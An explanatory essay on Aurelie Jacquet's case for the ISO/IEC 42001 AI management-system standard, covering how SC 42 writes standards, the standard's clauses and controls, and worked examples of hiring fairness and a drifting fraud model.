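# Aurelie Jacquet on ISO/IEC 42001: AI management systems and their certification

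## Jacquet, AI standards and the gap between principles and practice

ISO/IEC 42001 is the international standard for AI management systems, the policies, roles, processes and records by which an organisation directs and checks its development or use of AI. ISO and IEC, two international standards organisations, published it in December 2023. Aurelie Jacquet chairs the committee that represents Australia in international work on AI standards, and has made the case for ISO/IEC 42001 in talks, slides and interviews. She starts from published responsible-AI principles, which set goals such as fairness, transparency and accountability but do not say how to reach them. Jacquet argues that the standard turns these goals into measures that an organisation can carry out and an outsider can check.

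Jacquet came to AI from finance. *Aurelie Jacquet*, a profile published by the national standards body Standards Australia, describes more than 18 years of legal practice in financial services. Around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, that work included compliance for algorithmic traders, who use computer programs to place market orders automatically. A wave of new regulation followed the crisis. Jacquet discussed its effect in 2023 at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, in a session transcribed in Digital Watch's *International multistakeholder cooperation for AI standards*. Compliance staff had wanted a body of best practice to draw on so that the new rules would be "industry informed". Australia sought to help write the international standards on AI in 2018 for the same reason. In December of that year, Jacquet became chair of IT-043, the Standards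 Australia committee that represents the country in that work.

Jacquet is also an AI expert for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, and according to IT Brief New Zealand has belonged to a group that advises Australia's industry department on safe and responsible AI. Jacquet runs a consultancy, Ethical AI Consulting, and in a 2026 interview on the podcast Technology and Security mentioned recent work on published accounts of good AI practice from Amazon Web Services and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. Jacquet helped to shape the standard and advises companies on responsible AI for a living, and so has a stake in the standard's success.

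### What a standard is

The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards bodies, one for each country, and a state may nominate either a public or a private body, as *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) explains. IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers electrical and electronic technology. The two run a joint committee on information technology, and in 2017 they set up a subcommittee under it, SC 42, to write AI standards. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) lists its five working groups: foundational standards, data, trustworthiness, use cases and computational approaches. SC 42 also shares a group on governance with another subcommittee.

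National bodies send experts to these groups. The experts revise a draft until no important party has a sustained objection, which is roughly what "consensus" means here, and the national bodies then vote on it. The number of standards has grown quickly. In the slides *Implementing GenAI responsibly*, Jacquet (2024) counted 25 published and 31 in preparation. By October 2025, when SC 42 held its plenary meeting in Australia, Standards Australia (2025) counted 39 published and 45 in preparation.

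An ISO standard is voluntary unless a contract, a regulator or a law requires it. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself, whereas a product standard sets requirements for what is sold. For a program that scores loan applications, a product standard might fix a test and a maximum error rate. A management-system standard requires the lender to name who is responsible for the program, study whom it could harm, choose suitable tests, keep records and correct faults, but it lets the lender set the error rate. Both kinds are used for AI. APEC (2024), a report from the Asia-Pacific trade forum, sorts AI standards into governance standards, management systems and technical standards on topics such as terminology and data quality. The report has the same main title as a paper that Standards Australia's *Standards and Artificial Intelligence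 in the APEC Region* (2023) had announced as a joint publication with Jacquet.

Jacquet treats ISO/IEC 42001 as a middle course between prescriptive law and bare principles. A law binds everyone it covers and takes a legislature to change, and Jacquet said on Technology and Security that prescriptive law is very hard to adapt to a technology that keeps changing. Organisations found the principles in privacy law difficult to adopt "because you didn't know where to go". According to Standards Australia's *New AI Management System standard discussed in recent live event*, ISO/IEC 42001 is independent of any particular legal code and is reviewed every five years, with updates possible every two years or as needed. Five years is still a long time in AI, so whether the standard keeps up depends largely on how often SC 42 uses the two-year option.

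The separation from law also has a drawback. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that ISO and IEC guidelines keep legal compliance out of their standards to avoid creating barriers to trade. They write that this is partly why fundamental rights and ethics end up in technical reports that contain no requirements. ISO/IEC 42001 goes somewhat further, because it requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems may affect individuals and society.

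### From principles to controls

Jacquet's argument is spread over several years of talks and writing. Put together, it has four premises:

1. Responsible-AI principles state goals but contain no controls. A control is a specific measure that reduces or manages a risk, such as a required test, an approval step or monitoring.
2. Experts from many countries can agree on controls that suit any organisation.
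3. Outsiders can check whether an organisation has them in place.
4. International recognition makes it worthwhile to adopt them.

If all four hold, an organisation that adopts the standard can extend its use of AI responsibly and show others that it has done so.

The complaint about principles has the best support. In *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue*, which Jacquet co-wrote at Australia's national science agency, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) accept that principles are useful because they are not tied to a particular technology and each organisation can interpret them for its own setting. Without guidance on practice, though, principles leave practitioners with "nothing much beyond truisms". For example, a development team that accepts the principle of human-centred values still has to work out what to design, what to build and what to monitor over the system's life. Technical research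 had filled only part of this gap, because it concentrated on goals that can be expressed mathematically, mainly privacy and fairness, whereas ethical problems can arise at any stage and in parts of a system that involve no AI. The researchers reviewed 205 academic and 69 non-academic sources and drew from them a catalogue of reusable practices for governance, development and product design. Many such practices evidently exist, but a literature review of this kind cannot show how much harm they prevent.

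Lewis and colleagues, who were not involved in Jacquet's work, describe the same gap. Surveys show wide agreement on AI principles, but critics doubt that practice has followed. Some call the principles "ethics washing", a distraction from harmful conduct.

It is harder to settle whether one set of controls can suit every organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 is open to organisations of any size or sector, and Standards Australia recommends it to developers, buyers and government agencies. Jacquet thinks this is possible because the same problems recur. Jacquet said on the podcast that incidents involving intellectual property, bias and reliability were already the main concern in 2018, and that each move since then, first to generative AI and then to agents that carry out tasks by themselves, has called for a small adaptation of existing practice. Ashley Casovan of the Responsible AI Institute, a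 non-profit, took a different view at the 2023 forum. According to Digital Watch's transcript, Casovan said that AI "is not one monolithic thing" and that standards need to start from particular uses and the harms that go with them.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Jacquet rejects a single rule for transparency because the right amount depends on the use, and ISO/IEC 42001 itself lets each organisation choose its controls as long as it justifies the choice. So the countries have largely agreed on a procedure for choosing controls and a reference list to choose from. That is enough to support a modest version of Jacquet's premise, but a hospital and a shoe shop certified to the same standard may not have the same safeguards. Jacquet's remark that Australia and Singapore now agree on the key controls therefore makes their agreement sound closer than it is.

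Jacquet concedes that people trust in different ways, so no organisation can guarantee that others will trust its AI. It can instead offer "justified trust", meaning evidence from which people can make up their own minds. Certification provides such evidence because an independent body audits the organisation and states in writing that it meets the requirements. This is why Jacquet described ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023 as the "crown" of Australia's plan for AI standards. The certificate covers the management system, not any single AI product.

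The last premise is commercial and rests on the precedent of ISO/IEC 27001, the management-system standard for information security. Large buyers commonly ask suppliers whether they comply with it, and Jacquet wants them to ask about ISO/IEC 42001 just as routinely. Recognition across borders would make the newer standard more valuable, since a company that sells in several countries faces several sets of AI rules. Australia has adopted the text as a national standard, and so has Singapore, at a joint session that Jacquet dates to February 2025. Their laws still differ, but a supplier can prepare once for the part they share. Jacquet calls this harmonisation, as distinct from unification. ISO/IEC 27001 shows that demand from buyers can make a voluntary standard close to compulsory in practice, but SC 42 cannot create that demand by vote.

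The 2024 slides summarise this in one line, which Jacquet calls the "3Rs formula": "Robust repeatable process + Recognised internationally = Scale AI Responsibly". To scale AI is to move it from a trial or a single team into use across an organisation. In the 2026 interview, Jacquet said that an AI policy is "the first step, but it's not the last step", and that an organisation with a policy but no practices at the level of controls should not be scaling AI, because it will scale its risks as well. The formula's weakness is that a repeatable process also repeats its designers' bad choices, so the results depend heavily on who designs it.

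### Who writes the standards

Lewis and colleagues observe that standards work is slow and highly technical, and that most participants come from multinationals that can afford teams of experienced experts. Charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. Lewis and colleagues' immediate concern is with harmonised standards, which are European standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of meeting an EU law. The European committee for AI can adopt texts directly from SC 42, and they warn that SC 42's worldwide membership may further reduce the influence of the weaker European participants.

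People inside the process gave similar accounts at the 2023 forum. Nikita Bhangu, who led digital standards policy for the British government, said that large companies tended to represent industry even though most British technology firms are small or medium-sized, and that civil society lacked the money and expertise to take part. The government's technical team was also very small. Holly Hamblett of Consumers International, which has around 200 member organisations in about 100 countries, said that consumer groups were often not welcome and that consumers' interests were treated as an afterthought.

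More recent events fit the pattern. Amazon Web Services and Microsoft were two of the four sponsors that Standards Australia thanked for the 2025 plenary. The speakers at AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Exchange* (2026), held during the plenary week in April, came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and IBM as well as from government agencies and a hospital, and none came from a consumer organisation. Sponsorship and speaking slots are weak evidence of who drafts the standards, but the convenor of SC 42's working group on trustworthiness, who also spoke at the event, is a standards director at Huawei.

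The price of standards also limits who can read them. ISO and IEC sell their standards and use the income to pay for meetings and quality control. The European Court of Justice has found an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards, and Lewis and colleagues report that ISO and IEC went to court in response. ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard, so a small firm that wants to follow it normally has to buy it.

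Jacquet has three replies. The first is that ISO gives each country one vote and, in Jacquet's view, has an unmatched record of reaching consensus on complex issues. The voting rule does protect small countries against large ones, but it doesn't determine who sits in each delegation, and a multinational with staff in ten countries may have employees in ten delegations.

Jacquet's second reply is that a small delegation can still have influence. Australia's is small, and most of its experts were new to standards in 2018. They worked with other small countries to make the timetable manageable for people who cannot attend every meeting, and government money helped volunteers from non-profits and smaller businesses travel to plenaries. Standards Australia also trains people from Asia-Pacific countries to take part in international standard-setting, and supported the creation of the first Pacific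 regional standards body, which trade ministers endorsed in July 2025. Of the three replies, this one meets the objection most directly because it includes people who would otherwise be absent, though it depends on governments being willing to pay.

Jacquet agrees that mostly larger organisations, rather than small firms, take up standards, and says that work is under way to make standards easier to use. Australian experts have begun writing background papers for readers who were not involved in the drafting. These papers help firms follow a standard, rather than take part in writing one.

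These replies offer the least to consumers and other people affected by AI. In both 2023 and 2026, Jacquet described the right mix of experts as government, academia and industry. There is a case for giving industry a large role. Lewis and colleagues accept that practitioners make a specification technically correct, current and easier to apply, and controls written by companies can still be sound and open to audit. But the original aim was for industry to inform regulation, and someone refused a loan by an AI system might have asked for different controls.

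The alternatives to ISO and IEC also have problems. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports the view that government AI safety institutes could write standards faster than ISO and IEC, at some risk to their legitimacy. Cofone (2026), in *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, argues that AI providers, not regulators, increasingly set the standards for their own systems. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body for AI, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokers in the United States. A committee in which every member country has a vote is more open than a body that three AI companies design for their own industry, even though company employees hold many of the committee's seats.

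## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to put in place

The text SC 42 agreed on has seven clauses of requirements, numbered 4 to 10, and four annexes. India's edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), reproduces it unchanged. ISO standards use "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The word "fairness" appears in the introduction and in annexes of guidance and examples, but not in the requirements in clauses 4 to 10.

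### Clauses 4 to 10

The clauses fit the plan-do-check-act cycle, a quality-management scheme in which an organisation plans its work, carries it out, checks the results, corrects what went wrong and starts again. Clauses 4 to 7 cover planning, clause 8 doing, clause 9 checking and clause 10 acting. According to the introduction of the original edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), organisations need not implement the clauses in numerical order.

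Under Clause 4, on context, the organisation works out what it uses AI for, its role (developer, provider or customer, for example), whom its AI affects and which of those people's requirements it will address. It must also decide whether climate change is relevant. The main written result is the scope of the management system, which may cover only part of the organisation. Standards Australia expects many organisations to find this stage the hardest, because they first need an inventory of the AI they already use, and many people have to contribute to it.

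Clause 5, on leadership, requires top management to issue an AI policy and to assign responsibility for meeting the standard and for reporting on how the management system performs. The policy must suit the organisation's purpose, provide a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and to keep improving. It does not have to contain responsible-AI principles, although Annex B recommends including them and leaves the choice to the organisation. ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives an organisation a way to act on its principles, but the organisation has to supply most of them itself.

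Clause 6, on planning, requires the most. The organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against them and draw up a plan for treating those that need it. Designated managers must approve the plan and accept the remaining risk. The organisation must also set AI objectives, which must be measurable "if practicable". For each objective, it decides who will pursue it, what resources they will use, when they will finish and how the result will be evaluated.

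The same clause requires an AI system impact assessment, a documented study of how a system may affect individuals, groups and society. The assessment has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and take account of the place and legal system in which the AI operates. Its results feed into the risk assessment. The organisation therefore has to consider people outside it, whom an ordinary risk register can easily miss. ISO/IEC 42005, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment*, published in May 2025, gives detailed guidance. Its headings include the languages and places in which a system will run, the people it directly affects, its benefits and harms, and its possible failures. One annex explains how to use it with ISO/IEC 42001, and another sets out a taxonomy of harms and benefits.

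Clause 7, on support, requires the organisation to provide resources, keep evidence that its staff are competent, and make sure they know the AI policy and the consequences of ignoring the system's requirements. The organisation must also control its documents so that people can find the current version and nobody can alter an old one unnoticed.

Clause 8, on operation, requires the organisation to carry out its plans, apply its controls, supervise relevant outside suppliers, and repeat its assessments at planned intervals. A new risk assessment is also due when a significant change is proposed or occurs, but a new impact assessment is due only when one is proposed. This leaves a small gap, because if the mix of job applicants shifted without warning, an organisation reading the clause literally could leave the impact assessment until its next scheduled date.

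Clause 9 requires monitoring, internal audits by people who can be impartial, and a periodic review by top management. The organisation decides what to measure, as the data protection officer Henry Davies points out in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, a summary for privacy professionals. Under Clause 10, when the organisation fails to meet a requirement (a nonconformity), it must correct the failure, deal with the consequences, look for the cause and for similar cases elsewhere, and later review whether the remedy worked.

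### The controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A lists 38 controls in nine areas. Each area has one stated objective, except the area on the AI life cycle, which has two.

| Area | Controls | Example of a control |
|---|---|---|
| A.2 Policies | 3 | Review the AI policy at planned intervals |
| A.3 Internal organisation | 2 | Set up a process for reporting concerns |
| A.4 Resources | 5 | Document the data that a system uses |
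| A.5 Impact assessment | 4 | Assess possible effects on individuals and groups |
| A.6 AI life cycle | 9 | Define how to test a system and the criteria for using the tests |
| A.7 Data | 5 | Set requirements for data quality and meet them |
| A.8 Information for interested parties | 4 | Give people a way to report adverse impacts |
| A.9 Use of AI | 3 | Make sure that a system is used as intended |
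| A.10 Third parties and customers | 3 | Divide responsibilities with suppliers and customers |

An organisation doesn't have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs to address its risks, compares them with Annex A to check that it hasn't missed any necessary ones, and adds its own where the list doesn't cover what it needs. It records the necessary controls in a statement of applicability, which also justifies what it has included and excluded. One acceptable reason for excluding a control is that the risk assessment shows no need for it. The statement must also reflect every risk the organisation has identified, so a reader can trace each control back to a risk.

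The verb "document" occurs in 25 of the 38 controls in Annex A, and none of them contains a numerical limit. This makes the controls easy to audit, since an auditor can ask to see the records. But much of the annex therefore concerns what an organisation writes down about its AI, and an organisation can keep good records of a poor system.

Annex B gives guidance on each control. For instance, the control on reporting concerns is a single sentence, and Annex B adds options for anonymity, qualified staff, protection from reprisals and a reasonable response time. An organisation may depart from this guidance without explaining why in its statement of applicability. Annex C lists 11 possible objectives, including fairness, and seven sources of risk. Annex D discusses use of the management system in different sectors and alongside other standards.

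### An example: fairness in hiring

A hypothetical firm uses AI to score job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to a recruiter. It bought the tool from a supplier, and its website lists fairness among its values.

The firm limits the scope of its management system to recruitment. Top management issues an AI policy that commits the firm to treating applicants fairly and obeying discrimination law. Neither commitment is measurable yet, so under clause 6 the firm sets an objective that women's pass rate in the screening must be at least 80 per cent of men's in every quarter. The head of recruitment is responsible for meeting it.

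The impact assessment asks who could lose a job opportunity because of the tool. It identifies women returning from a career break and disabled applicants with unusual work histories. It also identifies a foreseeable misuse, which is that busy recruiters may treat the score as the final decision. The firm enters these findings in its risk assessment and chooses controls to match:

- a fairness test before any new version goes live (A.6.2.4 and A.6.2.5);
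- logs of the tool's scores (A.6.2.8);
- a way for applicants to report unfair treatment (A.8.3);
- checks on the supplier (A.10.3);
- a control of its own, under which a recruiter reads a random sample of the rejected applications.

The firm excludes the control on documenting design and development (A.6.2.3) because the supplier does that work, and it records this reason in the statement of applicability.

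In the first quarter, 600 men and 400 women apply. The tool passes 180 men, or 30 per cent, and 100 women, or 25 per cent. The women's rate is 83 per cent of the men's, so the firm has met its objective and files the figures.

Some months later, an internal auditor from another department compares the supplier's list of updates with the firm's test records and finds that one update went live without a fairness test. This is a nonconformity regardless of what the test would have shown, because the firm broke its own release rule. When the firm runs the test late, it finds that the new version passes 27 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's has fallen to 67 per cent.

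The firm goes back to the old version, and recruiters reread the applications that the new one rejected. It then looks for the cause and finds that the supplier installs updates automatically without telling anyone. The firm changes the contract to require notice and blocks any update without a test result on file. It also checks its other tools from the same supplier. After the next two updates, it confirms that the block works, and top management considers the case at its next review.

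The auditor found the fault because the firm had written down a test and a rule for using it. If the firm had only put the word "fairness" on a website, the auditor would have had no missing record to notice. This example is the best case for Jacquet's claim that controls make a principle checkable. The example also depends on the firm having picked a sensible objective, which the audit would not have tested.

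### Building on existing systems

Much of this procedure will be familiar to anyone who has worked with ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. Recent ISO management-system standards share a "harmonized structure", with the same clause numbers and titles and much of the same wording. (This structure is unrelated to harmonised standards in European law.) A firm that runs an ISO/IEC 27001 system has procedures for document control, internal audit and management review, and can extend them to AI. Standards Australia says conformity with ISO/IEC 27001 and with the quality standard ISO 9001 reduces the work of setting up and maintaining an AI management system.

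On *Technology and Security*, Jacquet described AI practices as "building blocks" that have to rest on existing privacy, security, risk and compliance work, and warned against running them in a silo. Security specialists once concentrated on protecting data, Jacquet said, but now have to protect the model as well. ISO/IEC 42001 names some of the new threats, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data from which a model learns. A separate AI team might know about such an attack but have no authority over the company's servers.

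Davies sees a similar overlap with privacy and expects organisations to benefit from combining the AI system impact assessment with the privacy assessments they already carry out. The procedures combine well, but the assessments cover different questions. A firm that simply renames its privacy form will probably not notice when a hiring tool handles every applicant's personal data lawfully but turns away too many women.

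ISO/IEC 42001 also depends on other AI standards. In 2024 Jacquet divided AI standards into those for data, models and organisations. The data standards include the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. The model standards include ISO/IEC 24029, on how well neural networks cope with disturbances, and a specification for testing AI systems. Jacquet placed ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards for organisations, with those on risk management and impact assessment. In this scheme, a management system ensures that someone tests the model, and a more technical document explains how. For bias, ISO/IEC 42001 refers readers to ISO/IEC TR 24027, which is only a technical report and so cannot oblige a firm to use any particular measure of fairness either.

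### Two published examples of practice

On the podcast, Jacquet cited two documents she had helped with as examples of good practice. The first, *Responsible AI Lens* (2025), is guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for teams that build AI for a specific use. It has eight focus areas, each with questions and suggested practices. AWS advises teams to start with the use case by defining the problem, checking that it needs AI and identifying the people concerned. Teams then assess benefits and risks, and set testable release criteria before designing their datasets.

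Jacquet particularly values this starting point. Jacquet estimates that about three quarters of AI incidents happen because people did not understand the requirements for their product or service, but gave no source, so the figure is best read as an adviser's impression. It fits the emphasis ISO/IEC 42001 places on purpose and context, which clause 4 puts ahead of any control.

AWS's lens is more detailed than ISO/IEC 42001. One of its practices, *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria*, covers conflicting goals, such as when stricter privacy makes a model harder to explain. A team maps the conflicts, sets limits on each measure and records its reasons. The practice's page cites two ISO/IEC 42001 controls, A.6.2.4 on testing and A.9.3 on objectives for responsible use. But AWS describes the contents of the lens as considerations, not requirements, and warns readers not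 to use it "as a compliance or assurance checklist".

The second document, CommBank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025), describes how the Commonwealth Bank of Australia develops, deploys and manages AI. When it released the report in February, CommBank (2026) said it was the first Australian bank to publish one like it. The report's examples include detecting fraud and scams, and spotting abusive messages in payment descriptions. According to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive, a dedicated forum oversees the bank's higher-risk uses of AI, and the bank's AI policy covers principles including fairness, transparency, privacy, reliability and accountability. Marketing-Interactive also reports that more than 27,600 employees have taken part in internal AI training.

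These arrangements resemble what clauses 5 and 7 require. Another lesson Jacquet draws is that the bank began with problems it knew well, such as fraud. Jacquet also accepts that a bank cannot publish everything without creating a security risk.

The lens is advice, and the bank's report describes the bank's own work and was prepared with help from a consultant who promotes ISO/IEC 42001. Both show that large companies can turn principles into working procedures, but neither tests whether the standard improves results. That would require comparing similar organisations with and without it.

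### The same process, different outcomes

The main objection to Jacquet's second premise, that one set of controls can suit any organisation, is that the standard specifies a process but not an outcome. An ISO help page lists "promoting fairness, inclusivity, and avoidance of bias" among the standard's core components. The standard itself requires an organisation to assess effects on people and set objectives, but Annex B only suggests fairness as one of those objectives. An organisation that chooses fairness should build it into its design, data and tests, but Annex B does not specify which measure of fairness to use or what score is good enough.

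The choice of measure can decide who gets an interview. Suppose a second hiring firm defines fairness as suitable women passing the screening as often as suitable men. Of its 100 male and 100 female applicants, 50 men and 30 women are suitable. Its tool passes 80 per cent of the suitable applicants in each group and nobody else, so 40 men and 24 women pass. The tool treats both groups equally by the second firm's measure but fails by the first firm's, because the women's pass rate is only 60 per cent of the men's. To reach 80 per cent while still passing 40 men, the firm would have to pass 32 women, two more than are suitable. Who counts as suitable is also open to dispute, especially if the firm judges it from its own past hiring.

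Both firms could comply with ISO/IEC 42001. A third firm that used the first firm's measure with a threshold of 60 per cent could also comply, provided that it recorded its reasons and met its legal obligations. A firm that misses its target also has some room to change it, because Annex B advises an organisation whose system fails its criteria to reconsider, among other things, the system's "performance requirements", while addressing the effects on people.

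Davies makes a practical version of this complaint, calling the standard "light on detail". This suits organisations developing their own frameworks but disappoints those that want a complete template.

A standard that covers every kind of AI arguably cannot set the same performance measures for all of them. The ratio of women's to men's pass rates, for example, is useful for screening applicants but meaningless for a system that monitors railway tracks. Under Annex B, performance criteria should follow from the task. It gives the example of an organisation that picks the F1 score, which combines two kinds of classification error, and then sets the value its system must reach. The OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026) notes that organisations can combine the standard with other frameworks and their own experience. Jacquet similarly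 said of bias on the podcast that no organisation has complete data, so each has to work out which trade-offs it can make safely.

Flexibility also helps the standard to last. One that had fixed error rates for the models of 2023 would need rewriting by now. Standards Australia says that ISO/IEC 42001 applies to any AI, including generative AI and systems that do not learn from data. In March 2026 the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved the 2023 text "without any modification", although AI agents had spread widely since it was published. This is modest evidence that the text has lasted, since adopting an international standard unchanged is also convenient.

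The reply is a good answer to the demand for one universal threshold, but it does less for a rejected applicant, who needs some threshold to apply and a way to find out what it was. An organisation has to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and may decide who sees the results of an impact assessment. Other rules can supply the missing limits. Annex D recommends combining ISO/IEC 42001 with sector standards and names examples for food and medical devices. It also lists employment as a sector but names no standard for it, so a hiring firm has to take its limits from discrimination law, its customers or its own judgement.

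## How risk is managed: ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and continuous monitoring

An organisation that sets its own limits for an AI system needs a method for choosing them and for noticing when the system goes outside them. The method in ISO/IEC 42001 closely resembles an older one in ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), a 16-page text for any organisation and any kind of risk. A third edition is in draft and will replace the 2018 text.

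### The ISO 31000 process

ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is a departure from what the organisation expected, and it can be good or bad. If a bank expects to lose $10 million to fraud this year, its risk includes the possibility of losing $5 million as well as $15 million. Because the definition ties risk to the organisation's own objectives, the organisation could overlook harm to outsiders that doesn't affect those objectives. To counter this, organisations following the guidelines should consider their obligations and the views of the people affected when deciding which risks are acceptable.

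Clause 6 of ISO (2018) sets out the process:

1. **Scope and criteria.** The organisation decides which activities to examine, and how much risk of each kind it will take.
2. **Identification.** It looks for risks, including those whose sources it does not control.
3. **Analysis.** It estimates how likely each risk is, how serious the consequences would be and how well existing controls work.
4. **Evaluation.** It compares the results with its criteria. It may then act, study the risk further, leave things as they are or reconsider the objective.
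5. **Treatment.** It can give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the event less likely or less harmful, share the risk through a contract or insurance, or knowingly keep it. It can also take more risk to pursue an opportunity.
6. **Monitoring and review.** It checks at every stage whether the process and its results are still sound.
7. **Recording and reporting.** It documents what it did and tells those who have to make decisions.

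In practice organisations go back and forth between these steps, and they should consult the people concerned at each one. According to the guidelines, a control may not have the effect its designers assumed, and a treatment can introduce new risks.

### What ISO/IEC 23894 adds for AI

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risk, in February 2023. It keeps the clause structure of ISO 31000, and many of its clauses do little more than refer back to the older standard. It adds nothing specific to AI for three of the eight principles in ISO 31000.

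The additions are mostly practical. An organisation should keep an inventory of where it develops or uses AI. When an AI system replaces an older one, the organisation can compare the risks of the two, which is fairer than expecting the AI to be perfect. It should also consider whether staff will lose expertise as they rely more on AI, and whether ready-made tools let people build systems they do not fully understand. People affected by a system can help define what counts as fair.

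ISO/IEC 23894 has three annexes, which cover common objectives, sources of risk and the AI life cycle. The third maps the steps of risk management onto the stages of that cycle, because the risks worth looking for depend on the stage. For example, a team can avoid a bias while it is still choosing training data, but can only detect and correct it once the finished model is running.

ISO/IEC 23894 also expands the ISO 31000 principle that risk management should be "dynamic", meaning it should respond as risks appear, change or disappear. According to the guide, this matters particularly for AI because the systems keep changing as they learn or as developers refine them, and because customers' expectations and the law can change quickly.

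### Guidance and requirements

ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are guidance. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) notes that an organisation can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 but not to ISO/IEC 23894. ISO/IEC 42001 turns much of the same process into requirements. For example, an organisation must design its risk assessment to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, and it must verify that its treatments work. An auditor can therefore ask for the last two assessments and for evidence that a treatment works.

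ISO/IEC 42001 refers to both guidance documents without making either compulsory:

- **ISO 31000** is the source of the definition of "control" in clause 3.21, as ISO/IEC acknowledges there, and appears in the bibliography.
- **ISO/IEC 23894** appears in two notes to clause 6.1.1. Note 1 recommends it for deciding how much risk to accept, and note 3 for putting risk management into practice. Annex C refers to it for more detail on objectives and sources of risk, and the bibliography lists it too.

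In both the original ISO/IEC 42001 and the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, clause 2 lists only ISO/IEC 22989, on AI terminology, as a document whose content counts as a requirement. A company could therefore manage its AI risks by a method other than ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894 and still conform.

ISO/IEC 42001 also shortens the definition of risk slightly, to the "effect of uncertainty", and requires the organisation to assess consequences for individuals and societies as well as for itself. This requirement partly closes the gap that ISO 31000 leaves for people outside the organisation, although the risks an organisation has to identify are still those that help or hinder its AI objectives.

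According to *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the definition of unacceptable risk to context, contracts or law. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a scoring method for AI risk, says the standard has no technical classification of AI failures and no method for scoring a particular system's exposure to risk. As with fairness, an organisation has to work out its own numerical measures and limits.

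### Dynamic risk management and algorithmic trading

One of Jacquet's 2024 slides recommends keeping AI systems "on a tight leash" through "dynamic risk management", which means first identifying the acceptable range of variation in a system's performance, then monitoring the system and adapting the controls as required. The slides do not mention ISO 31000, but these steps fit its process well. The range is a risk criterion, and adapting the controls is a form of risk treatment. Jacquet's version is narrower, since it concerns the performance of a running system, but it is also easier to act on, because a bank that has written down a range has a reason to respond when a figure falls outside it.

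Jacquet traces the approach back to the oversight of algorithmic traders. On Technology and Security, Jacquet said that a firm that leaves a trading algorithm unwatched can only work out afterwards what happened. Financial firms already used models and knew they had to monitor them. Most other companies were used to releasing a product and waiting for customer feedback, which is too slow for a system whose performance can fall without anyone changing it. Generative AI changes the task somewhat because its developers retrain it regularly, so the user has to check after each change that the system still performs as it should.

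The trading comparison supports this advice. Automation repeats mistakes at scale. A clerk who misreads a rule may mishandle a few dozen cases before a colleague notices, while a program can mishandle thousands overnight. Jacquet therefore wants a fail-safe, a way to take over from the algorithm and replace it with something safer. Traders called theirs a "red button", a name Jacquet avoids. Switching a system off may not help if customers still need the service.

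Algorithms also affect one another. One trading algorithm's offer to buy may prompt another to raise the price, and Jacquet expects the same from AI agents. A shopper's agent looking for tennis shoes could drive up their price by interacting with an agent the shopper never sees. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this effect.

Jacquet acknowledges that the comparison is weaker on visibility. Trading is digital and traceable, so a regulator can see which algorithm moved a price and ask the firm to justify the trade. Outside the markets, most such interactions are invisible. Jacquet sees the current push for registers of AI systems as a response to this, and suggests that regulators may eventually want records of how bots interact. Until such records exist, a company can monitor only its own side of an exchange. Trading also gives quick feedback, because a loss shows up in the accounts,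 whereas a lender may never learn that an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

### An example: a fraud model that drifts

Fraud detection is one of Jacquet's examples of a good use of AI, because banks have plenty of reliable data and a clear process. It is also a good test of monitoring, since criminals change their methods once a bank learns to stop them.

Suppose a bank handles 500,000 payments a week, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its model normally stops about 91 per cent of the frauds and wrongly blocks 0.6 per cent of genuine payments, or roughly 3,000. The bank accepts a detection rate of 85 to 95 per cent and allows at most 1 per cent of genuine payments to be blocked.

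The detection range has an upper limit because the bank learns of most missed frauds only when customers report them. If its reporting line broke down, those frauds would drop out of the figures and the detection rate would appear to rise. Reports take about two weeks to come in, so the bank knows each week's true rate only after that delay.

| Week | Frauds | Stopped | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
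| 5 | 1,000 | 910 | 91% |
| 6 | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |
| 7 | 1,000 | 780 | 78% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 760 | 76% |
| 9 | 1,000 | 750 | 75% |

The figure for week 7 arrives at the end of week 9 and triggers the fallback. The bank replaces the model with strict rules that hold any unusual payment until the customer confirms it. The rules stop 88 per cent of frauds but also hold 3 per cent of genuine payments, about 15,000 a week. The fallback is safer but expensive, and it shows how a risk treatment can bring a new risk, in this case late rent and unpaid bills.

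Investigators then find that most of the missed frauds follow a new pattern, in which callers posing as bank staff persuade customers to send money to a new payee. The model's training data predates this trick. The bank retrains the model on recent cases and tests it on others kept out of the training data. The new version stops 91 per cent of frauds and blocks 0.7 per cent of genuine payments, so the bank puts it into service.

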